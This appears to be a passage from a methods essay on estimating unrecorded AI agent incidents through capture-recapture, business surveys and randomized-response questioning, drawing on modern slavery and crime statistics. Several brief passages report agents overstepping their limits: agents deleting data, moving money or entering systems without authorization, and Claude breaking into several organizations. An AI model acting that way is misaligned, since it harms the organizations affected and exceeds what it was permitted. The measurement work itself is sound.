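Zens and Sigman tried 12 combinations of lists and time periods, and nearly all gave ranges close to the main one. The results also changed little under 243 sets of starting assumptions. But all these versions rely on the database's staff having noted every source for every incident, which they may not have done. Such omissions seem more likely to make the estimated number of hidden incidents too high, since missing overlap normally raises a capture-recapture estimate, though Zens and Sigman expect them to make it too low.

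Someone could sort the sources in an agent incident database in the same way. The AI Incident Database would be a poor choice because nearly all its reports come from the press, but Kumar and colleagues' registry draws on 17 kinds of source. The model could also estimate the losses from unrecorded incidents if it used money in place of deaths, and an insurer would find that more useful than the number of incidents alone.

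### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

In 2014 the British government published an estimate by the statistician Bernard Silverman that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) explains the estimate to general readers, and *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) contains the data. Local authorities, charities, police forces, other government bodies, the public and the National Crime Agency had identified 2,744 people between them, of whom only 252 were on more than one list.

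Silverman started with a log-linear model with no pair terms, then repeatedly added the pair term that most improved the fit until the next one was not statistically significant. Chao's bound, adjusted for six lists, gives a total of at least 13,500, which is above the official range. However, the lists ranged from 94 people for local authorities to 1,102 for the police, and such uneven sizes can make the bound too high.

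In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) objected that Silverman had used the same data to choose the pair terms and to calculate the interval, which ignores the uncertainty in the choice. They simulated 10,000 datasets from a model with a known hidden count of 8,432. Silverman's procedure should have produced intervals containing that number for 95 percent of the datasets, but did so for only 39 percent. Keeping every pair term raised the figure to 94 percent.

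They also objected to the assumption that there were no three-way interactions. When they started with all the two-way and three-way terms and removed the least useful ones, the estimate fell by half. The table compares their results with Silverman's original estimate and the latent-class models Silverman tried later.

| Analysis of the 2013 UK data | Estimated total | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Selected pair terms, six lists (the original method) | 11,400 | 10,000–13,200 |
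| All pair terms, five lists | 11,200 | 6,200–20,800 |
| Selected pair and three-way terms, five lists | 5,600 | 4,400–7,500 |
| Latent classes, six lists | 23,000 | 17,200–34,200 |
| Latent classes, four lists, without the public's reports | 12,000 | 10,100–14,500 |

Reports from the public sometimes lacked the detail needed to match them to other lists, and leaving them out nearly halved the latent-class estimate. Including or excluding a single unreliable list can therefore change the estimate as much as the choice of model does.

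Vincent, Bales and colleagues defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). Their critics, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, summarized the defense and answered it in *Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (2020). According to that summary, the defenders argued that richer countries had no reliable method before this one, and that the objections would "disqualify the entire field of statistical modelling". They also thought the simulation should have used a model without the four pair terms that Silverman's procedure had dropped. Whitehead and colleagues replied that the method should work whatever the truth is. They are right, since an analyst with real data doesn't know which terms are zero.

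Chan, Silverman and Vincent have since developed a correction that accounts for how the terms were chosen, which widens the UK range to 9,300–14,300. In one test, their corrected intervals contained the true value in 90 percent of 500 simulated datasets. The correction largely addresses the objection about the intervals, but not the one about three-way interactions.

Official opinion is also divided. In 2020, Britain's Office for National Statistics advised against repeating the method. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) recommends it as the cheapest and least biased option, though its authors work at the Rights Lab in Nottingham, where Silverman was also based in 2019.

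Whitehead and colleagues suggest tracking the number of known victims over time instead, because its limitations are at least obvious. That would be bad advice for agent incidents in 2026, because developers began searching much harder in July.

Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, tested these methods against known answers by treating one list as the whole population. In one test, that list was the local authorities' list of 94 people, 40 of whom were also on other lists. Binette and Steorts gave each method only those 40 and the overlaps between the other lists, then compared its estimate with 94. Across 11 such tests with data from three countries, a log-linear model with selected pair terms gave intervals that contained the true number about 90 percent of the time, and its estimates were typically 16 percent too low. A latent-class model's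 intervals contained the true number 60 percent of the time, and its estimates were about 40 percent too low.

The log-linear model did fairly well in these tests. However, everyone in the tests was on at least one list, and people on none may be much harder to find. Researchers could run the same test on agent incidents by estimating the length of one developer's list from the overlaps between the others.

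### Why longer lists don't solve the problem

The UK estimates of 5,600 and 11,300 (the five-list version of the original analysis) come from models that fit the data about equally well. Of two standard measures of fit, the Akaike information criterion favors the lower estimate and the Bayesian information criterion favors the higher one.

Binette and Steorts, building on work by Link (2003) and by Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, explain why more data of the same kind would not reveal how many cases are missing from every list. The lists show only how the known cases are distributed among the combinations of lists. To estimate the number of hidden cases, the analyst must assume a rule that connects them to the known ones, and the lists contain no evidence about whether that rule is correct. Statisticians call this problem non-identification. Longer lists only narrow the interval around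 the rule's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

In the three-list example, the rule is that the odds ratio between A and B is the same for incidents on C as for those not on C. Suppose A is a press database, B is a regulator's file and C is a list of AI developers' announcements. Journalists and regulators can both read the announcements, so whether one of them records an announced incident may have little to do with whether the other does. If the developer says nothing, both may depend on the victim coming forward, which would make the odds ratio higher for incidents not on C.

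The table shows how the estimate changes with the odds ratio for incidents not on C. Every row fits the seven known counts perfectly.

| Odds ratio off C ÷ odds ratio on C | Hidden count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 84 | 348 |
| ½ | 168 | 432 |
| 1 (no three-way interaction) | 336 | 600 |
| 2 | 672 | 936 |
| 4 | 1,344 | 1,608 |

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting a range based on the largest three-way interaction that seems plausible. If the analyst thinks the odds ratios could differ by up to a factor of two in either direction, the total lies between 432 and 936. Allowing for chance as well widens the range to about 310 to 2,560. This wide range is more accurate than a narrow interval that assumes the rule holds.

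Binette and Steorts also give a formula for the error in the total when the assumption of no three-way interaction is wrong (or, with more lists, no interaction among all of them at once):

relative error in total = true share on no list × (estimated hidden count ÷ true hidden count − 1)

If three-quarters of incidents are hidden and the model's estimate includes only a third of those, the error is 0.75 × (1/3 − 1) = −0.5, so the estimated total is half the true total. In one set of calculations, moderate differences in how easy cases were to find produced an error of this size. Adding a third list reduced the error considerably, but using up to six lists barely reduced it further.

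Latent-class models do not avoid the problem. The overlaps between lists can determine the hidden count on their own only if there are at most half as many classes as lists, so at most two classes for four lists. Zens and Sigman allowed up to 100 classes. Their data on deaths and dates provide some extra information, but they acknowledge that the model still rests on assumptions nobody can test.

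### Which lists could work for agent incidents

Useful lists would come from organizations that discover agent incidents in different ways. Five candidates seem plausible, although none is fully independent of the others.

| List | Incidents it would mostly contain | Likely dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' log reviews | Actions by agents whose logs the developer holds, including ones victims missed | Developers warn victims and regulators |
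| Victims' reports | Visible damage | Many victims learn of an incident from the developer |
| Insurance claims | Costly incidents at insured companies | Insurers and security firms often work on the same case |
| Regulators' filings | Incidents serious enough to trigger a legal duty | Filings often follow a developer's or victim's discovery |
| Security firms' cases | Break-ins at companies that can pay for an investigation | Findings may lead to a claim or a filing |

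Most of these links would increase the overlap and make simple estimates too low. For example, if the organizations that OpenAI warned in September 2026 report incidents, their reports will match OpenAI's list almost perfectly and make that list look nearly complete. The analyst should therefore count only the incidents that victims noticed before anyone warned them.

Other lists may overlap too little. A developer has no logs from criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers, but a security firm may investigate their attacks. The analyst could restrict both lists to agents that run on developers' own systems. Human rights researchers have faced too much and too little overlap at once. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's page *Multiple Systems Estimation* discusses victims who, if known to a charity, were very likely to be known to religious organizations but very unlikely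 to be known to the state.

Merging closely related lists, such as insurers' and security firms' cases, can change the estimate substantially. When Silverman merged the two smallest of six lists of trafficking victims in the Netherlands, the log-linear estimate rose from about 60,000 to 146,000. Researchers should decide how to group the lists before they see any estimates, and also publish the results for other groupings.

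Small numbers may be an even greater obstacle. If every count in the three-list example were a tenth as large, the expected number of incidents on all three lists would be 0.6. More often than not, no incident would be on all three, and the formula would give a hidden count of zero. Silverman's data from New Orleans, with 185 known victims on eight lists, are closer in size to what researchers could collect about agents. The estimate was about 1,000 victims under a strict rule for adding pair terms, and 3,400, with no upper limit, under a looser rule.

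Incidents also tend to be found in groups, as when one search uncovers many break-ins by the same agents. Whitehead and colleagues raise this point about trafficked people who travel together. The usual formulas assume each case was found independently, so their intervals will be too narrow unless the analyst counts each group once.

These estimates require a record of every source that reported each incident. Since 2019 the British government has merged repeated referrals of the same person into a single record without keeping all the sources, and the Commissioner's review found that this makes a new estimate from those data impossible. An agent incident registry could easily make the same mistake when it removes duplicates.

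Insurers and developers may not want to share their cases with each other, but they could give them to a trusted third party for matching. For the New Orleans study, Silverman received only the number of people on each combination of lists, with the organizations identified by letters.

As with two lists, the best list to add would be a random sample of logged runs, if it is large enough to contain at least a few dozen incidents. Researchers could then merge the other lists into one and compare it with the sample, as in the narrower estimate above.

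## Surveys of organizations that may have been affected

A company that notices an agent deleting its files may restore them from a backup and tell nobody. The incident then doesn't appear on any list, but researchers can still find it by surveying companies. Criminologists use similar surveys to measure the "dark figure", the crime missing from police records.

### How crime surveys work

The largest example is the US National Crime Victimization Survey, which the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics has run since the 1970s. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) describes the survey's probability sample, in which every household has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can scale up the answers to the whole country. In a typical year, interviewers reach about 240,000 people in 150,000 households.

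Interviewers begin with screening questions that describe different kinds of events, because people forget things or don't think of them as crimes. The questions cover the six months before the month of the interview. For each event, the interviewer fills in a detailed incident form, which lets statisticians classify the event by their own definitions instead of the victim's. The interviewer also records on the form whether anyone told the police and, if not, why.

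That last question gives the reporting probability directly. In 2024, Americans aged 12 or older experienced 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people, 11.2 of which, or 48 percent, were reported to the police. For property crimes the share was 30 percent, ranging from 75 percent of vehicle thefts to 25 percent of other household thefts. Those other thefts were nearly 13 times as common as vehicle thefts, but only about four times as common among crimes reported to the police.

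The figures for rarer crimes are much less reliable, because even a very large sample contains few such crimes. The share of robberies reported to police apparently rose from 42 to 73 percent in one year, while the share of rapes and sexual assaults fell from 46 to 24 percent. Both changes were statistically significant by the bureau's test, but victims' reporting habits are unlikely to have changed that much.

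The closest model for a survey of agent incidents is a British survey of businesses, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Interviewers spoke to a random sample of 2,112 businesses, mostly by phone, and read out a list of possible breaches and attacks in the past 12 months. They asked about each one "even if they ended up having no impact on you". Forty-three percent of the businesses had noticed at least one.

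Among those businesses, 40 percent had told someone outside the business about their most disruptive breach. But that figure includes telling a bank or an IT contractor, and businesses are probably less likely to report an ordinary breach than their worst one, so the share of all breaches that reached a public authority must be considerably lower.

### Memory, wording and who answers

Respondents forget some incidents and remember others as more recent than they were, an error criminologists call telescoping. Suppose a group of companies noticed 100 agent incidents in the past year and 60 the year before. If respondents forget 20 of the recent incidents and misdate 15 of the older ones to the past year, the survey records 95. That is close to the right total, but people mostly forget minor incidents and misdate memorable ones, so the survey overstates how serious the incidents were.

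A shorter recall period reduces forgetting but captures fewer incidents. Interviewers can control telescoping more easily if they return to the same respondents, as they do in the American survey, because they can check whether someone described the same event in the previous interview. In a one-off survey, they can ask for the exact date and encourage respondents to look it up in emails or repair tickets.

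Question wording also has a large effect. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics gave a random half of its sample a redesigned questionnaire. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports that the new version produced a violent crime rate of 28.7 per 1,000 people, 23 percent higher than the old version's 23.3. For household thefts other than vehicle theft, the new rate was 32 percent higher. Without the split sample, these differences would have looked like a rise in crime. Anyone who changes the questions in an annual agent survey should likewise test the old and new versions on random halves of the sample.

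Another problem with surveying businesses is that one person must answer for the whole organization. DSIT's interviewers ask for the senior person with the most responsibility for cyber security. That person would probably know if an agent had broken into a server, but might not know if one had sent refunds to the wrong customers. In a large company, the respondent should receive the questions in advance and have time to ask the engineering, customer service, finance and legal departments.

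DSIT completed interviews with 7 percent of the businesses it tried to contact, or 13 percent after allowing for unusable and ineligible records. A low response rate biases the results if the businesses that answer differ from those that don't, and having had an incident may affect whether a business answers. Suppose 30 percent of businesses had an agent incident. If those businesses are half as likely as others to respond, the survey result will be 18 percent. If they are twice as likely, perhaps because the topic interests them, it will be 46 percent. DSIT weights its results by size, sector and region, which corrects for differences in those characteristics but not for the effect of incidents on who responds.

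### The 2026 surveys of agent incidents

Companies that sell protection against agent incidents sponsored most of the 2026 surveys on them. One survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes secure computing, found that 65 percent of respondents had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. Token Security, which sells tools for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, as the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) discloses.

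Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reported 88 percent. AvePoint (2026), a data protection company, reported 88.4 percent. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported confirmed incidents separately from near misses in its survey.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals, organizations of various sizes | agent-related incidents | 65% |
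| Gravitee | 750 technology executives in the US and UK, companies with at least 250 employees | security or privacy incidents, experienced or suspected | 88% |
| AvePoint | 750 leaders in data management, security or AI | agent-related security incidents | 88.4% |
| VentureBeat | 107 organizations with more than 100 employees | confirmed incidents | 18% |
| VentureBeat | the same 107 | near misses | 36% |

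Definitions could explain much of the range. Including near misses triples VentureBeat's figure to 54 percent. Gravitee combined experienced and suspected incidents, so confirmed incidents could account for almost any part of its 88 percent. People tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the numbers. The news site Claw Times reported that 88 percent of companies in Gravitee's survey had "experienced" incidents. AvePoint described its own 88.4 percent as "incidents" in June and as "breaches" in August, in *Why Do 88% of Organizations Get Breached by AI Agents?* (2026).

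Even similar questions from the same publisher gave different answers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), published five days before the Token Security report with a different sponsor, Zenity, reported that 47 percent of surveyed organizations had had a security incident involving an agent.

The British survey gives a reason to doubt the highest figures. Among UK businesses with at least 250 employees, 69 percent had noticed a cyber breach or attack in the past year, including fraudulent emails. Gravitee surveyed companies of the same minimum size at about the same time, and a third of its respondents were British. Agents alone are unlikely to have caused security or privacy incidents at more companies than all cyberattacks combined. Some agent incidents, such as accidental leaks, may not count as cyberattacks, but it is more likely that Gravitee's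 respondents were unusual or counted incidents they only suspected.

No respondent in the Token Security survey reported an incident without a material impact on the business. In the British survey, only 19 percent of businesses that noticed a breach or attack suffered any negative outcome, and the median cost of the worst one was £0. Token Security's questions may have encouraged respondents to report an impact, or respondents may have mentioned only incidents that had one. Either way, the Token Security survey probably missed many minor incidents, even though its headline figure is high.

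None of the sponsors says it drew a random sample of organizations. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed individual professionals, so its 65 percent is a share of responses and may include more than one from the same company. VentureBeat's 18 percent is the most useful figure because it covers only confirmed incidents. But even if its 107 organizations were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 12 to 26 percent.

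### From the share affected to a rate

These surveys give the share of organizations with at least one incident, while an insurer needs the number of incidents. If incidents occur independently and every organization has the same expected number per year, the chance that an organization has none is e^(−rate). This gives:

incidents per organization per year = −ln(1 − share affected)

If VentureBeat's 18 percent refers to one year, the rate is −ln(0.82), or about 0.20 incidents per organization per year. Gravitee's 88 percent gives −ln(0.12), or about 2.12. Gravitee's rate is almost 11 times VentureBeat's, even though its percentage is only about five times as high, because at a rate of 2.12 most affected organizations would have had more than one incident.

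The formula can also convert between recall periods. Kroll, a risk consultancy, found that 76 percent of organizations had a security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years. That implies an average of 1.43 incidents per organization over two years, or 0.71 per year. At that rate, 51 percent of organizations would have at least one incident in a single year.

The assumption of equal risk is certainly wrong, because a bank running thousands of agents has more chances for an incident than a bakery running one. Kroll's figure ranged from 54 percent of the organizations with the best security practices to 89 percent of those with the worst, so even the two groups' average incident rates differ almost threefold. Unequal risk makes the formula's answer too low, because repeat incidents at high-risk organizations add to the total without increasing the number of organizations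 affected.

Suppose 80 of 100 companies average 0.05 incidents a year and the other 20 average five. In a typical year, about 24 companies will have at least one incident, and the formula will give a rate of 0.27 incidents per company. The true average is 1.04, almost four times as high.

Statisticians often describe unequal risk with a gamma distribution, in which a smaller value of k means greater inequality. The conversion then becomes:

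incidents per organization per year = k × [(1 − share affected)^(−1/k) − 1]

The table shows how much the answer depends on k.

| Distribution of risk | Rate if 18% affected | Rate if 65% affected | Rate if 88% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| Riskiest tenth expect 33% of incidents (k = 1) | 0.22 | 1.86 | 7.3 |
| Riskiest tenth expect 44% of incidents (k = 0.5) | 0.24 | 3.6 | 34 |

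Moderate inequality between organizations hardly affects the estimated incident rate when 18 percent of them are affected, but when 88 percent are, the rate could be 2 or 34, and the survey provides almost no information about which is right. A narrower definition or a shorter recall period would lower the percentage, which would make the result more useful.

Even a low percentage can mislead if incidents are spread very unevenly across organizations. DSIT estimated that 19 percent of UK businesses were victims of cyber crime in the past year, which the formula converts to 0.21 crimes per business. But DSIT also asked victims how many crimes they had experienced, and the total came to 5.19 million across 1.42 million businesses, or about 3.7 per business, which is 17 times the formula's result.

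Most of those crimes were phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages, often to the same business repeatedly. For all other cyber crimes, the formula gives 0.03 crimes per business, and the actual count was about 0.05. Agent incidents could resemble either group. A faulty agent may repeat the same mistake every day until someone notices, so a survey should ask for the number of incidents instead of calculating it from the share affected.

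### When one answer outweighs the rest

Asking for numbers creates a different problem. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) that a few extreme answers often account for most of a survey's estimate of cybercrime losses. If one person in a sample of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, scaling up to a population of 200 million adds $10 billion to the estimate. That person may have misunderstood the question, typed an extra zero or lied.

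Such errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss to balance someone else's exaggeration. Estimates can be wrong even if everyone answers accurately. If a few victims suffer most of the losses, a random sample of people will usually include too few of those victims, and occasionally too many.

A single extreme answer can also distort an estimate of the number of incidents. Each business in the British sample represents about 670 businesses on average. At that weight, a single answer of 999 crimes would add about 670,000 to the national total, or 13 percent of the published estimate. An answer of 9,999 would add 6.7 million, more than the whole estimate.

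These numbers are realistic. According to DSIT's technical report, interviewers in the previous survey had to enter 999 12 times when a respondent gave a higher number. DSIT has since raised the limit to 9,999 for several questions. Interviewers read unusually high answers back to the respondent, and researchers listen to recordings of the most doubtful interviews. In the latest survey, researchers changed the answers of two organizations. They could not confirm one organization's figure, so they changed it to "don't know", and they raised several figures for a large business whose true numbers exceeded the limits.

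DSIT has also stopped publishing average costs and now gives the median and other percentiles, which extreme answers barely affect. These describe a typical business well, but they can't provide a total or a base rate. The median number of agent incidents would be zero in any survey where most organizations had none. Researchers who need the average should call back the respondents who gave the five highest answers, and publish the average both with and without those answers so readers can see how much they change it.

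### A questionnaire for agent incidents

A usable agent survey could combine the American incident form with the British way of reaching businesses. If interviewing began in January 2027, the questions might be:

1. Between July 1 and December 31, 2026, did your organization use AI agents? (The interviewer would first read out a definition.)
2. About how many tasks did you give them in that period? Does this number come from logs, from bills or from a guess?
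3. Did any of your agents do the following without authorization, and how many times: delete or change data; reveal information; spend or move money; enter an account or system; disrupt a service; cause any other harm?
4. Did an agent belonging to someone else do any of these things to your organization? How many times?
5. Did anything block an agent before it could do one of these things? How many times?

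The interviewer would then ask about up to five incidents from questions 3 and 4, chosen at random if there were more:

6. On what date did it happen, and when did someone first notice?
7. Who or what noticed it: monitoring software, an employee, a customer, the AI developer or someone else?
8. What evidence do you have that an AI agent was responsible?
9. What was the damage, and how long did it take to repair?
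10. Did the same incident affect any other organizations? How many?
11. Whom did you tell outside your organization: the AI developer, customers, an insurer, a regulator, the police or the public? If nobody, why not?

The final question, for every organization that uses agents, would be:

12. For what share of agent tasks do you keep logs, and does anyone check them?

Researchers can estimate incidents per run by dividing the weighted number of incidents from question 3 by the weighted number of runs from question 2. Incidents from question 4 need a separate total because the agents responsible did not belong to the respondent. Question 5 keeps near misses out of the incident count, and question 8 separates confirmed incidents from suspected ones. Question 10 lets researchers avoid counting an incident more than once when it had several victims.

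Choosing incidents at random avoids a weakness of the British survey, which collects details only about each company's most disruptive breach. If companies are more likely to report serious incidents, using only the worst ones would overestimate the reporting probability. A random selection gives the right average if researchers give more weight to incidents from companies that had more than five.

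Getting a large enough sample is harder than writing the questions. In the British survey, only 31 percent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, and far fewer are likely to use agents. If a tenth of businesses do, 2,112 interviews would include about 210 agent users. To estimate a share of 18 percent to within two percentage points, researchers would need about 1,400 agent users, which would require about 14,000 completed interviews. At a 7 percent response rate, they would have to contact about 200,000 businesses.

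A more practical design would use a one-minute screening call to find companies that use agents. It would sample larger companies and software firms at higher rates, then use weights to correct for this. The few hundred heaviest users of agents should all be in the sample. Each would then represent only itself, or slightly more after adjusting for refusals, so an extreme answer from one of them would distort the overall estimate much less. DSIT could test a few of the questions cheaply by adding them to its annual survey, which already asks about AI use.

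Some companies would still hide incidents they know about. Promising confidentiality helps, and randomized response, which conceals what each respondent's answer means, may help further.

### Incidents that respondents never noticed

Even honest respondents can't report incidents that their organizations didn't detect. DSIT lists this first among its survey's limitations and warns that it may make the figures too low. The problem is probably worse for agents. In the past year, 82 percent of respondents to the Token Security survey had discovered agents that they hadn't known about. Gravitee estimated that almost half of large companies' agents had no active monitoring or security. Two of the organizations that Claude had broken into would have answered "no" to question 4 before Anthropic contacted them in July.

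Undetected incidents also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and notices two, while another has five and notices four. A survey would show twice as many incidents at the second company, even though it had only half as many. Researchers can use question 12 to compare companies with similar monitoring, but not to find out how many incidents those companies missed in total.

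To estimate the share of incidents that organizations notice, researchers could ask a random subsample of survey respondents to let auditors examine their logs. If the survey found 0.2 noticed incidents per organization per year, and the subsample had noticed 10 of the estimated 40 incidents in its logs, the corrected rate would be 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8 incidents per organization per year. That would probably still be too low, because organizations that keep good logs and agree to an audit are likely to notice a larger share of their incidents than the rest.

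## Randomized response and other indirect questions

A company that noticed an agent incident and kept quiet about it may also deny it in a confidential survey, because a court could still demand the survey's records. Indirect questions deal with this by making it impossible to tell from one company's answer whether it had an incident, while still letting researchers estimate how many companies did.

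### Warner's spinner

The idea comes from Stanley Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965). To apply his design to agents, an interviewer would hand the respondent a spinner that points to statement A three-quarters of the time and to statement B the rest of the time:

- A: "In the past year, one of our AI agents caused an incident that we did not disclose outside the company."
- B: "In the past year, none of our AI agents caused such an incident."

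The respondent spins the spinner out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether the statement it points to is true. A "yes" may come from a company with a concealed incident whose spinner landed on A, or from a company without one whose spinner landed on B.

Let π be the true share of companies with a concealed incident, p the chance that the spinner points to A, and λ the share of respondents who say yes. Adding up the two ways to get a "yes" gives:

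λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Solving for π gives Warner's estimate:

π = (λ + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

If p is 0.75 and 350 of 1,000 respondents say yes, the estimate is (0.35 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ 0.5, or 20 percent.

The spinner makes the estimate less precise. With n respondents, its variance is:

variance = π(1 − π) ÷ n + p(1 − p) ÷ [n(2p − 1)²]

The first term is the variance that truthful answers to a direct question would have, and the second is the variance the spinner adds. In this example they are 0.00016 and 0.00075, so the standard error is 3.0 percentage points instead of 1.3. Researchers would need about 5,700 respondents to match the precision of 1,000 truthful direct answers.

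The added noise can be worth accepting, because a larger sample reduces noise but doesn't correct for lies. If everyone follows the spinner honestly, Warner's estimate with 1,000 respondents is more accurate than a direct question when more than about 14 percent of the affected companies would deny their incident if asked directly. With 5,000 respondents, the threshold falls to about 6 percent.

The choice of p trades precision against privacy. At p = 1 the question is direct, and at p = 0.5 the answers contain no information. At p = 0.75, a company that says yes has a 43 percent chance of having concealed an incident, compared with 20 percent for the average company, so a cautious lawyer might think the method offers little protection.

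### Forced response, the crosswise model and lists

Later designs are easier to explain to respondents. In forced response, the random device sometimes dictates the answer:

*Roll a die without showing anyone. If you roll a 1, say yes. If you roll a 6, say no. Otherwise, answer truthfully: in the past year, did one of your AI agents delete or change a customer's data without your company telling the customer?*

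The estimate subtracts the "yes" answers that the die produced and scales up the rest:

π = (λ − chance of a forced yes) ÷ (1 − chance of a forced yes − chance of a forced no)

If 30 percent say yes, the estimate is (0.30 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6), which is again 20 percent.

The crosswise model needs no die. The respondent reads two questions and says only whether the two answers are the same or different:

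1. *Was your mother born in January or February?*
2. *In the past year, did one of your AI agents enter another organization's system without permission, and did your company keep this quiet?*

About one mother in six was born in those months, so Warner's formula applies with p = 1/6 and λ as the share who answer "the same". If 70 percent do, the estimate is 20 percent. Nobody has to say yes, and neither answer seems more incriminating.

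In a list experiment, a random half of the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many are true of their company, without saying which:

- We have trained staff to use AI agents.
- We have changed our main AI supplier in the past year.
- We use agents to translate documents.
- We have hired someone mainly to manage agents.

The other half also see a fifth statement: "In the past year, an agent spent or moved money without authorization, and we did not report it." If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second group's is 2.2, the fifth statement is true of about 20 percent of companies. A company loses this protection if all five statements are true of it, so the harmless ones should rarely all be true together.

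List experiments are very imprecise because the answers to the harmless statements vary so much. If the counts have a standard deviation of about one, a survey of 1,000 companies gives a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. Malesky, Gueorguiev and Jensen (2015), in *Monopoly Money*, could use a list experiment to study bribery in Vietnam because they included it in a survey of 20,000 businesses.

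The gain in honesty may be smaller than this noise. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that the bias in direct answers was typically under 10 percentage points. But the bias can be much larger. In a survey described in Pacific Standard's *Flipping Coins to Find the Truth*, 65 percent of the sample had voted against a "personhood" measure, but only 40 percent said so when asked directly.

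### Asking about other companies

The network scale-up method avoids asking respondents about their own company at all. Researchers first used it to estimate deaths in the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, by asking people how many of the victims they had known. A security chief could likewise say how many companies they know well, and how many of those had an agent incident that never became public:

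estimated share = known companies with an incident ÷ all known companies, both added up over all respondents

If 500 security chiefs know 20 companies each and report a total of 300 with a concealed incident, the estimate is 300 ÷ 10,000, or 3 percent. People are bad at guessing how many companies they know, so researchers estimate this number using groups of known size. If 5 percent of the companies in an industry merged last year and a respondent knows two that did, that respondent probably knows about 40 companies. Using several such groups makes the estimate steadier.

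Because each respondent covers many companies, this method handles rare events much better than the designs above, but it misses well-kept secrets. If security chiefs hear about only one in five of the concealed incidents at companies they know, the true share in the example is 15 percent, not 3. To estimate that fraction, researchers could ask companies that admit an incident how many outsiders know about it, but those companies probably kept it less secret than the ones that still deny it. The method works best for incidents that security staff gossip about but journalists never hear of. Even then, respondents may count a rumor as an incident, or blame an AI agent for an ordinary hacker's work.

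### Do people answer more honestly?

The clearest test is to question people whose true answer is already known, for example from police or medical files. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, found six such studies. All the participants had the sensitive trait, so every denial was false. Wrong answers averaged 38 percent with randomized response, compared with 42 percent in face-to-face interviews, 46 percent by telephone, 47 percent on paper questionnaires and 62 percent on computers.

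This advantage is modest and uncertain, since each average had a standard error of about 10 points or more. Face-to-face interviews did better than randomized response in two of the five studies that compared methods.

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also analyzed 32 studies in which the true answers were unknown. They usually treated the higher estimate as the more accurate one, which assumes that nobody falsely admits to anything. By this standard, randomized response did better on 168 of 226 questions, and its advantage grew with the sensitivity of the topic.

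Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested that assumption on 1,685 members of a German online panel. The survey asked about two things that almost none of the members could have experienced, receiving a donated organ and having Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Among the roughly 550 people asked directly, nobody reported a transplant and two reported the disease. The crosswise model gave estimates of 8 percent for the transplant and 5 percent for the disease.

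Careless answers could produce such errors. Someone who picks "same" or "different" at random has a 50 percent chance of either, which pulls the estimate toward 50 percent. If the true share is zero and 16 percent of people answer at random, the crosswise estimate will be 8 percent. Höglinger and Diekmann suspected a mixture of causes, including birthday questions that didn't produce the expected share of yeses and people who rushed through the instructions.

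A larger experiment shows how this error can be mistaken for honesty. Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better* (2018), had 6,152 American online workers play a dice game for a $2 bonus and then asked whether they had cheated. In one version, players privately predicted a die roll and reported whether they had been right. One in six should have been right by chance, so Höglinger and Jann could calculate from the number of claimed wins that about 25 percent had cheated.

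Direct questions, forced response and a related design all gave estimates below 5 percent. The crosswise model came closer to the true rate, at about 15 percent, but only 7 of those points came from actual cheaters, 28 percent of whom it identified. The other 8 came from the 11 percent of honest players whom it wrongly counted as cheaters. In a second version, where the computer recorded the rolls and only 5 percent cheated, the direct question was about right and the crosswise estimate was 8 points too high.

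Forced response tends to err in the opposite direction, because innocent people dislike saying yes. Suppose 5 percent of companies have concealed an incident, and half of the respondents who must say yes because of their die roll say no instead. Only about 12 percent will say yes, and the formula will give an impossible estimate of minus 7.5 percent. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reported nine experiments, several of which produced negative estimates. Respondents worried that others would interpret an innocent answer as an admission. The problem disappeared when the researchers presented the behavior as desirable, which would be hard to do with a concealed security breach.

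### When a manager answers for a company

Surveys about business corruption are the closest precedent for surveys about agent incidents, because both ask one person to admit something on behalf of a firm, and they give little reason for optimism. In Kraay and Murrell's *Misunderestimating Corruption* (2016), managers of 527 Peruvian firms answered seven sensitive questions about matters such as tax evasion and unfair dismissal. They tossed a coin in private before each question and had to say yes if it came up heads. At least half the answers should therefore have been yes, even if every manager was innocent, but the shares were between 32 and 42 percent. For unfair dismissal, the usual formula would put the proportion of guilty managers at minus 36 percent.

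The coin tosses still helped detect evasive managers. An innocent manager who follows the rules has less than a 1 percent chance of seven noes, yet 14 percent of the managers gave seven. Kraay and Murrell used this pattern, along with the answers to a direct question about bribes, to estimate how many managers were evasive. When asked directly, 19 percent had said that firms like theirs made informal payments to officials, and the corrected estimate was 58 percent.

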